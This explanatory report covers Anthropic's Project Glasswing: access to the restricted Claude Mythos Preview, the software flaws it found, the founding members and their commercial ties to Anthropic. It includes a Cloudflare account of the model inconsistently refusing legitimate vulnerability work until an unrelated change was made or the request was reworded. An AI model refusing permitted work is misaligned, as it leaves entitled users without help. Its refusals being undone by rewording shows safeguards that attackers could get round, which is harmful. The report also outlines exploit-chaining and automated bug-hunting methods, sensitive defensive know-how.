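# Project Glasswing: its founding members and the terms of access to Claude Mythos Preview

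## What is Project Glasswing, and why did Anthropic restrict the model?

Project Glasswing is a program through which Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, gives selected organizations access to AI models with unusual hacking ability so they can find and fix flaws in important software. It began on April 7, 2026 with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release. The program had twelve founding members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organizations that Anthropic did not name. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, explains that the name refers to the glasswing butterfly, whose transparent wings let it hide in plain sight, as an old flaw can go unnoticed in code that many people have read.

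### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million front-door locks that all spring open when someone pulls up hard on the handle. The defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. It is also a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it. Pulling up on the handle to get in is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. If the manufacturer learns of the defect and sends customers a replacement part, that part is a patch. It protects only the households that fit it, and the others may be worse off because a burglar can now study the part and work out what was wrong with the lock.

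Under responsible disclosure, a locksmith who notices the defect writes to the manufacturer privately and leaves time for a fix before publishing the details. In software, the usual wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if one comes sooner, according to Anthropic's progress report of May 22, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished the skill of finding vulnerabilities from that of developing exploits that use them, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

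### What Claude Mythos Preview is

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that can write, reason, program and do research. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account that Anthropic published on launch day, says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its hacking abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". OpenAI, by contrast, had directly trained its GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, to identify software vulnerabilities. If these abilities come with general progress, every company working on general progress will develop them.

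Mythos Preview's improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, is clearest in a test on the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since fixed them. When Carlini's team asked Opus 4.6 to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which normally confines a hijacked page, so these exploits alone would not give an attacker access to an ordinary user's computer. In another routine test, the team ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched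 programs.

To search for vulnerabilities, the researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked the model to find one, using a prompt of about a paragraph. The model read the code, guessed at possible vulnerabilities, ran the program to check them and wrote a report. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy judged whether each report was real and worth attention. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training started such a search overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

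Outside testers found both an advance and limits. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), described the model as a step up over earlier models in a field that was already moving quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, records that an early version completed a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defenses. The same version failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

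### The leak and the launch

The public learned of the model by accident. On March 26, 2026, Nolan reported for Fortune in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026) that a draft blog post about "Claude Mythos" had been in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that Anthropic's web publishing system made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, which nobody had done for these files. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed the store after Fortune alerted the company.

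The draft already contained the idea behind Glasswing. It described a model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and proposed early access for organizations that would use it for defense, "giving them a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases". Anthropic therefore did not improvise the restricted release to contain the embarrassment. Investors also took the draft seriously. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, noted that shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% after the first report. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were founding members of Glasswing less than two weeks later.

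On April 7 Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and announced the project, with up to $100 million in usage credits (prepaid use of the model) and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By then, many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the announcement, including officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

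### The three flaws Anthropic published

Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. The company could describe very few of them, because more than 99% had not yet been patched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes. These digital fingerprints let Anthropic prove later that it had a given document on that day, but they don't show whether the document is sound. The launch announcement highlighted three of the vulnerabilities.

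**OpenBSD** is an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls and other sensitive equipment. The flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. The code also had a second mistake. If one report both closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one, the program tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted. This could happen only if the start of the stretch was both below one number and above a higher one, which is normally impossible. But the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around like a car's odometer, so a start point about 2^31 away from the real data made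 both comparisons come out true, and the machine crashed. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings.

**FFmpeg.** Many programs use FFmpeg to encode and decode video. The flaw found in it was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing it. FFmpeg divides each frame of a common video format into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with the number 65,535 reserved for parts that belong to no slice. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536. One real slice then has the reserved number, so the program treats empty space as a neighboring part of the picture and writes data where it should not. Random testing almost never produces such a frame. Carlini and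 colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Mythos Preview combined several kernel vulnerabilities, none of which would have been enough alone, to give a user with an ordinary account complete control of the machine. Linux hides the location of its own data in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory does not know where to make the change. One flaw revealed the memory layout and another made the change. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit.

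The announcement described all three examples as patched. For Linux, this can be true only of the particular chain it referred to, because Carlini and colleagues wrote the same day that most of their Linux exploits were either still unpatched or only just fixed.

On their own, the three examples amount to a crash, a minor memory error and an attack by someone who already has access to the system. The more alarming case, a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, appeared only in the technical account. With no human help after the first request, the model wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

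It was harder to judge whether the thousands of unpublished findings were as good as the few published ones. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic had not disclosed how often the unfiltered output was wrong. The May 22 report partly answered this objection. By then, reviewers, nearly all of them from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model overstated severity more often than the 89% agreement reported at launch had suggested.

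### Why defenders went first

Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos Preview starts from the fact that a model that can find security flaws for defenders to fix can find the same flaws for attackers to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to do all the work of turning a flaw into a complete attack. A Chinese state-sponsored group had already used an earlier Claude product to break into some of the roughly 30 organizations it targeted.

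Restricting the model would not prevent others from matching its abilities for long. In April, Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On June 2, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models, meaning models of comparable hacking and coding ability, within 6 to 12 months. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated to Platformer in April that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would catch up in finding bugs in about six months. OpenAI announced its own restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, within ten days of the Glasswing launch.

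Anthropic said it did not release the model publicly with filters because good enough filters did not exist. It relies on safeguard classifiers, automatic systems that detect dangerous requests or outputs and can block them. These are hard to apply in cybersecurity because a company testing its own network and a criminal probing someone else's may type the same words. For Glasswing members, Anthropic used the classifiers only for monitoring and relied on vetting the members instead of blocking. For a public model, it planned to block outright malicious uses, such as writing computer worms, and in most cases exploit development.

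Anthropic therefore concluded that the people who maintain the most widely used software should get the model first. Carlini and colleagues pointed to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but defenders now depend on them. The team expected defenders to come to depend on AI models too, after a dangerous period in which attackers might gain more.

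A head start helps defenders only if they can fix flaws in time, and finding flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic restricted the model and set the terms of access at its own discretion. The system card states in a footnote that the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on managing the most severe risks from its models, did not require the restriction.

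### The plan for wider release, and what followed

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer other Mythos-class models to everyone eventually, after testing new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. That model was Opus 4.7, whose cyber abilities Anthropic deliberately reduced, as ITPro reported. Security professionals would be able to apply to a Cyber Verification Program for looser safeguards if the standard ones obstructed their legitimate work.

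Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public sooner than its statements had implied. On June 2 it wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Anthropic later wrote that it and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the testing must have been under way by June 2. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same model in two configurations. Anthropic blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity in Fable 5, but lifted the relevant safeguards in Mythos 5, which it offered to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with those in Glasswing.

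The main events of 2026 after the leak were these:

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview.
- **May 22:** Anthropic reports that it and its partners have found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities.
- **June 2:** Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview.
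- **June 12:** Anthropic disables both models for all customers after a US export control order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).
- **June 30:** Anthropic announces that the US Department of Commerce has lifted the controls, as MeriTalk reported.
- **July 1:** Fable 5 returns worldwide, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
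- **September 1:** Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
- **October 6:** Anthropic expands the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and assigns Glasswing members to the highest, Specialized Access.
- **November 9:** Anthropic introduces Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
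- **December:** Vetted organizations alone can use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, while the public has Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards.

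## Who are the twelve founding members?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic named twelve organizations as members of Project Glasswing. They are the cloud companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft; the device maker Apple; the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; the Linux Foundation; and Anthropic itself. Of the eleven outside partners, ten are businesses and one, the Linux Foundation, is a nonprofit.

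Anthropic's page *Claude Project Glasswing* lists all twelve as "launch partners". Salmon's *Anthropic launches Glasswing AI cyber coalition with partners* (2026) reports that George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, called his company a "founding member". "Partner" on its own can cover many more organizations. In June Anthropic wrote of "roughly 50 initial partners", which included organizations it had not named. Press accounts are a poor guide to the number, since ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* listed eight partners, Nolan nine and Salmon eleven, and none of them counted Anthropic.

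| Member | What it controls | Business with Anthropic at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | The cloud platform AWS | Parent company Amazon: investor, main cloud provider, chip supplier, seller of Claude, competitor |
| Anthropic | The Claude models and coding tools | Runs the project |
| Apple | iPhones, Macs, their operating systems, the Safari browser | None mentioned in the launch announcement |
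| Broadcom | Chips, VMware infrastructure software | Chip supplier and lender |
| Cisco | Routers, switches and other network equipment | Investor |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon, security software for computers and servers | Technical partner, exposed to competition from Anthropic |
| Google | Google Cloud, Android, the Chrome browser | Investor, cloud and chip supplier, seller of Claude, competitor |
| JPMorganChase | Its own banking and payment systems | None mentioned in the launch announcement |
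| Linux Foundation | Hosts open-source projects, including the Linux kernel | Channel for Anthropic's donations |
| Microsoft | Windows, the Azure cloud, the Edge browser | Committed investor, cloud supplier, seller of Claude, customer, competitor |
| Nvidia | AI chips and the software that runs them | Committed investor, chip supplier |
| Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and other security products | Customer, exposed to competition from Anthropic |

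### What the members control, and how a flaw there would spread

Anthropic justified its choice of founding members by pointing to the software they maintain. On launch day, it wrote that their "foundational systems" make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". An attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in, and it is shared when many organizations depend on the same code. A flaw in Windows, for example, can endanger thousands of hospitals at once.

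AWS, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud platforms, which rent computers to other organizations. Several customers often share one physical machine, and software called a hypervisor keeps their programs and data apart. An attacker who knew of a serious flaw in a hypervisor could rent a machine for a few dollars, break out of it and read the data of other customers on the same hardware, without getting past those customers' own defenses. But a cloud company can repair its hypervisor for all of its customers, often before they know anything was wrong.

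Apple, Google and Microsoft all make operating systems and browsers. Microsoft builds Edge on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, so many flaws in Chrome are also flaws in Edge. Similarly, nearly every browser on the iPhone uses WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, so a malicious web page that exploits WebKit can threaten people who never open Safari. All three companies can send a fix straight to most of the devices that need it. The main exception is Android, because many phone makers adapt Google's code and send out the updates themselves.

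Nvidia is best known for the processors that train and run AI models. Each processor needs a driver, a program that lets the operating system use the chip, and part of the driver runs with the highest privileges on the machine. An attacker with limited access can use a flaw in that part to take complete control of the machine. The cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft all rent out Nvidia processors, and Anthropic runs Claude partly on them, so one flawed driver could affect all four companies at once.

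Broadcom is also a chip company, but since 2023 it has owned VMware, whose hypervisor many businesses and governments use in their own data centers. As in a public cloud, an intruder in one virtual machine could take over the host and then every other machine on it. Repairs are slower than in a public cloud, however, because each customer has to install them. Cisco's customers also have to install updates themselves, on the routers and switches that carry their network traffic. Updating a router usually interrupts the network, so operators put it off. An attacker who controls a router can watch or redirect traffic, and ordinary security software cannot run on the device to catch the intrusion.

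CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products that need deep access to their customers' systems. Falcon, CrowdStrike's main product, monitors laptops and servers from inside the operating system and, by the company's count, collects a trillion events a day. In July 2024 a faulty Falcon update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights in many countries. The accident gives an idea of how many computers an attacker could reach through the same channel. Palo Alto Networks' firewalls stand between a company's network and the internet, so attackers anywhere can probe them, and a flaw can let an attacker into the network.

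JPMorganChase, the only bank among the twelve, fits Anthropic's description less well. It writes a lot of software, but mostly for its own use, so a flaw in its code would not spread to other companies' computers. It would instead harm other banks and businesses by holding up payments. The bank is also a large user of the kinds of software that other members make, and it has to install the patches that most of them write.

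Of the twelve members, the Linux Foundation has the widest reach and the least direct control. The Linux kernel runs servers, Android phones and much network equipment. The foundation hosts and funds the kernel and many other open-source projects, but each project's maintainers, some of them volunteers, decide what goes into the code. The foundation could therefore pass findings and money to maintainers, but unlike Apple or Microsoft, it could not order a fix. Anthropic used it this way from the start, sending $2.5 million through it to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two efforts to make open-source software more secure.

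Anthropic's place on the list makes sense for a similar reason. Programmers use its Claude Code tool to edit source code and run commands on their computers, so a flaw in the tool could affect the software they write for others.

### Investors, suppliers, customers and rivals

Six of the eleven outside partners had invested in Anthropic or agreed to finance it by the launch or shortly afterwards. Anthropic did not mention these ties in the launch announcement, although it had disclosed most of the deals separately.

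Amazon has the most extensive ties to Anthropic. It had invested about $8 billion in the company by March 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics. In April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon promised up to $25 billion more ($5 billion at once and the rest as Anthropic met milestones), and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The day before the Glasswing launch, Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner".

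Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in 2022, $2 billion in 2023 and $1 billion in January 2025, DatacenterDynamics reported. It also designs the TPU, one of the three families of chips Anthropic uses to train and run Claude. On April 6 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, starting in 2027. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs biggest compute deal yet with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Anthropic called the agreement its largest commitment to computing so far. On April 7 it named both companies as Glasswing partners.

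Broadcom had made an even less conventional arrangement a week earlier. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that took effect on March 31 and that Anthropic made public in October in its stock market filing. An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Instead of cash, Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying as it falls due. Broadcom was thus preparing to become one of Anthropic's major creditors just as it joined the project.

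On November 18, 2025, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic also committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, powered by Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and Anthropic agreed to make Anthropic's models run efficiently on Nvidia's chips and to adapt future chips to suit those models. Microsoft was also a customer, since it had built Claude into its Copilot assistants.

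Cisco's stake was probably far smaller. Its investment arm joined a $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025, but Anthropic (2025) named it as one of many participants and did not give its share. On April 6, Google Cloud (2026) named Palo Alto Networks as one of thousands of companies that used Claude through Google's cloud.

The two security companies also had reason to see Anthropic as a threat. Their shares had fallen after the leak in March because investors feared that AI models would reduce demand for traditional security products. Nolan noted that investors had the same worry a month earlier, when Anthropic launched Claude Code Security. CrowdStrike's Kurtz presented AI as a source of business, arguing that more capable AI needs more security and that this was why Anthropic had picked his company. CrowdStrike assessed Mythos Preview's implications for security before the launch and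 contributes data from Falcon to the project.

At launch, Anthropic did not mention an investment by Apple or JPMorganChase, or a supply contract with either. It may have other dealings with them, but any argument from public information that Anthropic favored its financial backers has to be based on its ties to the other members.

The financial ties grew after April. Fortune (2026) reported in June that court documents put Google's stake at about 14%, while outsiders had to estimate Amazon's because the company did not disclose it. Exact figures came out only when Anthropic sold shares to the public. The final prospectus showed that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% on November 19, the first day of trading (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for stakes worth about $308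 billion at the offering price. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering. That sale totaled $26 billion (Technopolis News, 2026, *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO*), which leaves $6 billion for the other buyers: Broadcom, Microsoft and three chip companies that Anthropic had not named as Glasswing partners (AMD, Micron and TSMC).

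Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic did not give them a formal say in how it ran Glasswing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board.

Anthropic's dependence on the same companies is harder to dismiss. By November it had committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, payable whether or not it used the computing capacity. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had grown from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution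 partners, and competitors", and that it might be hard to foresee or limit the resulting conflicts of interest. Leaving any of the three out of Glasswing would have been commercially awkward, even if Anthropic had seen no security reason to include them.

### Why Google and Microsoft joined a rival's project

Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Microsoft develops its own models and is a major investor in OpenAI. Both nevertheless agreed to let Anthropic, a competitor, advertise that they were using its best model.

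Google and Microsoft had a strong reason to join because of their own software. Anthropic had reported finding previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, which almost certainly include Windows, Chrome and Android. Other organizations would be using Mythos Preview whether or not the two companies joined, and attackers would eventually get comparable models. Joining also made technical sense for Microsoft, because the search method Anthropic described in April worked best when the model could read a program's source code, and most Windows source code is private. Outsiders can run a model on the finished program, but Microsoft can also give it the source code and the means to fix what it finds.

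ITPro inferred that Google had joined because none of its Gemini models could yet offer the same benefits, and thought this made Google perhaps "the most consequential partner". The inference is plausible, since Anthropic and the British government's testers had both reported an advance over earlier models. But Google would have had reason to join even if Gemini had been just as good, because two models are likely to miss different flaws and a company that protects billions of users benefits from a second search. Its membership shows that it thought Mythos Preview was worth using, but doesn't establish that it thought Gemini had fallen behind.

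Google and Microsoft also had a commercial interest in Claude's success. Members could use Mythos Preview through Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds or Anthropic's own service, and cloud providers keep a fee when they sell Claude. Google was also a shareholder, so it gained if Anthropic did well. Both companies competed with Anthropic, but they also already bought a great deal from it and sold a great deal to it.

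Anthropic took some risk by letting competitors work with an unreleased model. It later warned investors that its cloud partners might learn things about its operations that could help their competing products. In April it evidently decided the risk was worth taking, or that it could not credibly claim to protect the world's most important software without the makers of Windows, Android and Chrome.

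### How Anthropic chose the members

Anthropic has not published its criteria for choosing the founding members, as the Tech Jack Solutions company blog also observed. The closest it comes is on the project page, where it describes its partners as "the organizations responsible for the infrastructure billions of people depend on". That description excludes a small software company, but it does not explain why Anthropic included Cisco but not another maker of network equipment, or why JPMorganChase was the only bank.

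Public information suggests that Anthropic approached the companies privately. Kurtz said that Anthropic "chose" CrowdStrike, and Anthropic did not describe any way to apply for a founding place, though it invited open-source maintainers to apply for access through a separate program. By April 7, only twelve days after the leak, many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had probably chosen some of them before the public knew that the model existed.

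Anthropic has not said who within the company chose the founding members, when it approached each one, whether anyone declined, or whether it let partners suggest others. It briefed US officials before the launch, but it is unclear whether they influenced the list. Anthropic's announcement did not mention any security standard for the founding members. When the company expanded the project in June, it said that each new organization would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, as 9to5Mac (2026) reported. The founding members may have gone through the same checks. Anthropic proposed in April that an independent body might eventually take over the work, but no such body existed to choose the first members.

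Importance to the world's software accounts for more of the twelve names than investment in Anthropic does. Apple and JPMorganChase were included although Anthropic mentioned no investment by either, while Salesforce was not, although its venture arm had joined the same 2025 funding round as Cisco's. Still, the list alone is not enough to separate the two explanations, because most of the few companies that can afford to finance and host a leading AI developer also run the computing systems that everyone else depends on.

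The group may have been politically useful to Anthropic, whether or not that was a reason for choosing its members. The US Department of Defense had designated the company a supply chain risk, and ITPro noted that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple had supported its legal challenge. ITPro suggested that a public partnership with so many large companies could give Anthropic more leverage over the government.

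### Who was missing from the named list

OpenAI and Meta were the most notable companies not among the founding members. Meta runs WhatsApp and Facebook, which have billions of users, so it seems to meet Anthropic's description of its partners. OpenAI had its own models capable of hacking and soon started a restricted program for them. Anthropic invited other AI companies to help set industry standards, but the invitation did not include access to Mythos Preview.

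Mozilla was also not a founding member, although Anthropic had tested the model on Mozilla's Firefox browser and the makers of the other leading browsers, Google, Microsoft and Apple, were all included. Samsung was not one either. It is one of the largest makers of Android phones, and its customers depend on it to pass on many of Google's fixes. Samsung and NATO joined only in June, according to 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times.

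At launch, Anthropic highlighted flaws in Linux, OpenBSD and FFmpeg, but only Linux had an organization representing it among the founding members. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source programs, was not a founding member either, although Anthropic gave it $1.5 million the same day.

All eleven outside partners had their headquarters in the United States. This may be because Anthropic presented the project partly as a matter of security for the US and its allies, though the software is used worldwide. The list included no government agency, hospital group, telephone company, or electricity or water supplier. These organizations do not usually write the software that others depend on, but an attack on them can do serious harm. In June, Anthropic said its expansion better represented companies responsible for communications and hardware.

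Nvidia and four other founding members of Glasswing later belonged to a second coalition, without Anthropic. On July 27, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a cyber defense group whose 37 founding members included Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. IBM, Adobe and Red Hat, none of which Anthropic had named in April, also joined. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta did not, according to Callahan in *Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance Has 37 Members*.

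An organization missing from the list in April could still have had access, as one of the more than 40 that Anthropic did not name.

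## Who were the other 40 or so organizations?

In a single sentence at launch, Anthropic wrote that "over 40" additional organizations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" could use Mythos Preview to scan and secure their own systems and open-source ones. It did not name any of them, and its project page lists only the twelve founding members. Outsiders know about the rest from a few organizations' own statements, unnamed sources, and passing mentions in Anthropic's later reports.

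### How many there were

Eleven outside founders and at least 41 others make at least 52 organizations, not counting Anthropic. Anthropic rounded this total to "approximately 50 partners" on May 22 and "roughly 50 initial partners" on June 2. If it rounded to the nearest ten, the total was between 52 and 54 and the unnamed group had 41 to 43 members, but it may have rounded more loosely.

Press counts differ mostly because reporters counted different things. Nolan's "roughly 40 more organizations" covers only the unnamed group, as does the "about 40 additional organisations" in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, Reuters, 2026). The figure of about 50 in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* includes both the founders and the unnamed group. Platformer described the whole initiative as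 having more than 40 companies, which is too low unless that count leaves out the founders.

The group may also have grown during April. Three days after the launch, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported that some large banks already had the model and others expected it within days. Anthropic's June figure refers to organizations with access "in early April", so it may not include banks that joined a week or two later.

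### Which organizations had access

The organizations below are only a small part of the group. Some may not have belonged to it, because Anthropic also let testers outside Glasswing use Mythos Preview.

| Organization | Who disclosed its access | Link to Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The company, May 18; Anthropic, May 22 | Member |
| Goldman Sachs | Its chief executive, April 13 | Probably a member |
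| Morgan Stanley | Its chief executive, mid-April | Probably a member |
| Bank of America | Unnamed sources, April 10 and 21 | Member from the start, according to one source |
| Citigroup | Unnamed sources, April 10 and 21 | Unclear |
| Oracle | The company, undated; its April updates contain fixes found with the model | Probably a member |
| Mozilla | Its chief technology officer for Firefox, April | Anthropic grouped it with external testers |
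| curl | Its lead developer, May 11 | Received a report, but not the model |

CyberScoop's sources also named the security and data companies Netskope and Rubrik, but its *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* placed them among the roughly 150 organizations that joined in June.

### What Cloudflare found

Cloudflare runs a network that filters out attacks on millions of websites. In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, wrote that Anthropic had invited the company into Glasswing a few weeks earlier. Cloudflare then ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It published this account just as Anthropic was loosening members' confidentiality terms.

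Bourzikas thought the biggest change was that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into one serious exploit. In his example, a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. An attacker who puts other data there may be able to read and change the program's memory at will. The attacker can then make the program run pieces of its own code in a new order and take control of the whole system. A security team that saw only the first bug might rate it as minor and leave it in a backlog for years. Bourzikas did not describe a particular chain of this kind in Cloudflare's systems.

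The model also wrote and ran code to trigger suspected bugs, and revised its explanation if nothing happened. Other leading models found many of the same bugs in the same setup, but they tended to describe them thoughtfully without showing whether an attacker could use them. This fits Epoch AI's judgment that the main advance was in developing exploits.

Cloudflare had to build a lot of machinery around the model to get these results. It had learned that a single AI agent, told to find vulnerabilities in a repository of 100,000 lines, usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places to look before it runs out of working memory. So it divided the job:

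1. One agent maps the code and draws up a list of narrow tasks, each pairing a type of attack with a part of the program.
2. About fifty agents work through the tasks at once, testing their ideas by running code.
3. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report findings of its own, so it has nothing to do but criticize.
4. If the flaw is in a shared library, further agents check whether an outsider's input can actually reach it in each program that uses the library.

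Cloudflare considered the last of these steps the most important. Other steps merged duplicates and sent thinly covered areas back for another search.

Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate work, even though Glasswing members had a version without the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. It refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then did so after Cloudflare made an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. Bourzikas concluded that these refusals were real but too inconsistent to keep a public model safe. This supports Anthropic's reason for holding the model back, since an attacker could also keep rewording a request.

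False alarms were another limit, and Cloudflare got more of them from code in C and C++, which let programmers manage memory directly, than from code in safer languages such as Rust. Models asked to find bugs also tend to report some even when none exist. Mythos Preview's reports were less hedged than those of other models and easier to act on, but Cloudflare still relied on its checking steps.

Bourzikas did not say how many bugs Cloudflare had found, but four days later Anthropic put the number at 2,000, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic added that Cloudflare's team considered the false alarm rate better than that of human testers. That comparison probably describes findings that had already passed Cloudflare's checks, because the company had deliberately set its search to report too much.

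When Cloudflare let the model write patches, a few of them fixed the original bug but broke something else. Bourzikas used this to argue against a goal he had heard from other security teams, which was to install every patch within two hours of a flaw's publication. If testing a patch takes a day, a team can meet that goal only by skipping the test. He recommended designing systems so that even unpatched flaws are hard to exploit, for example by blocking attacks before they reach the application. He acknowledged that Cloudflare sells products that do this, but the argument also holds for companies that buy from someone else.

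### The banks

JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named. On launch day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of other large US banks to a meeting in Washington and urged them to take the model seriously. *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Insurance Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the officials mentioned no specific threat but encouraged the banks to run the model against their own systems. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were already testing it.

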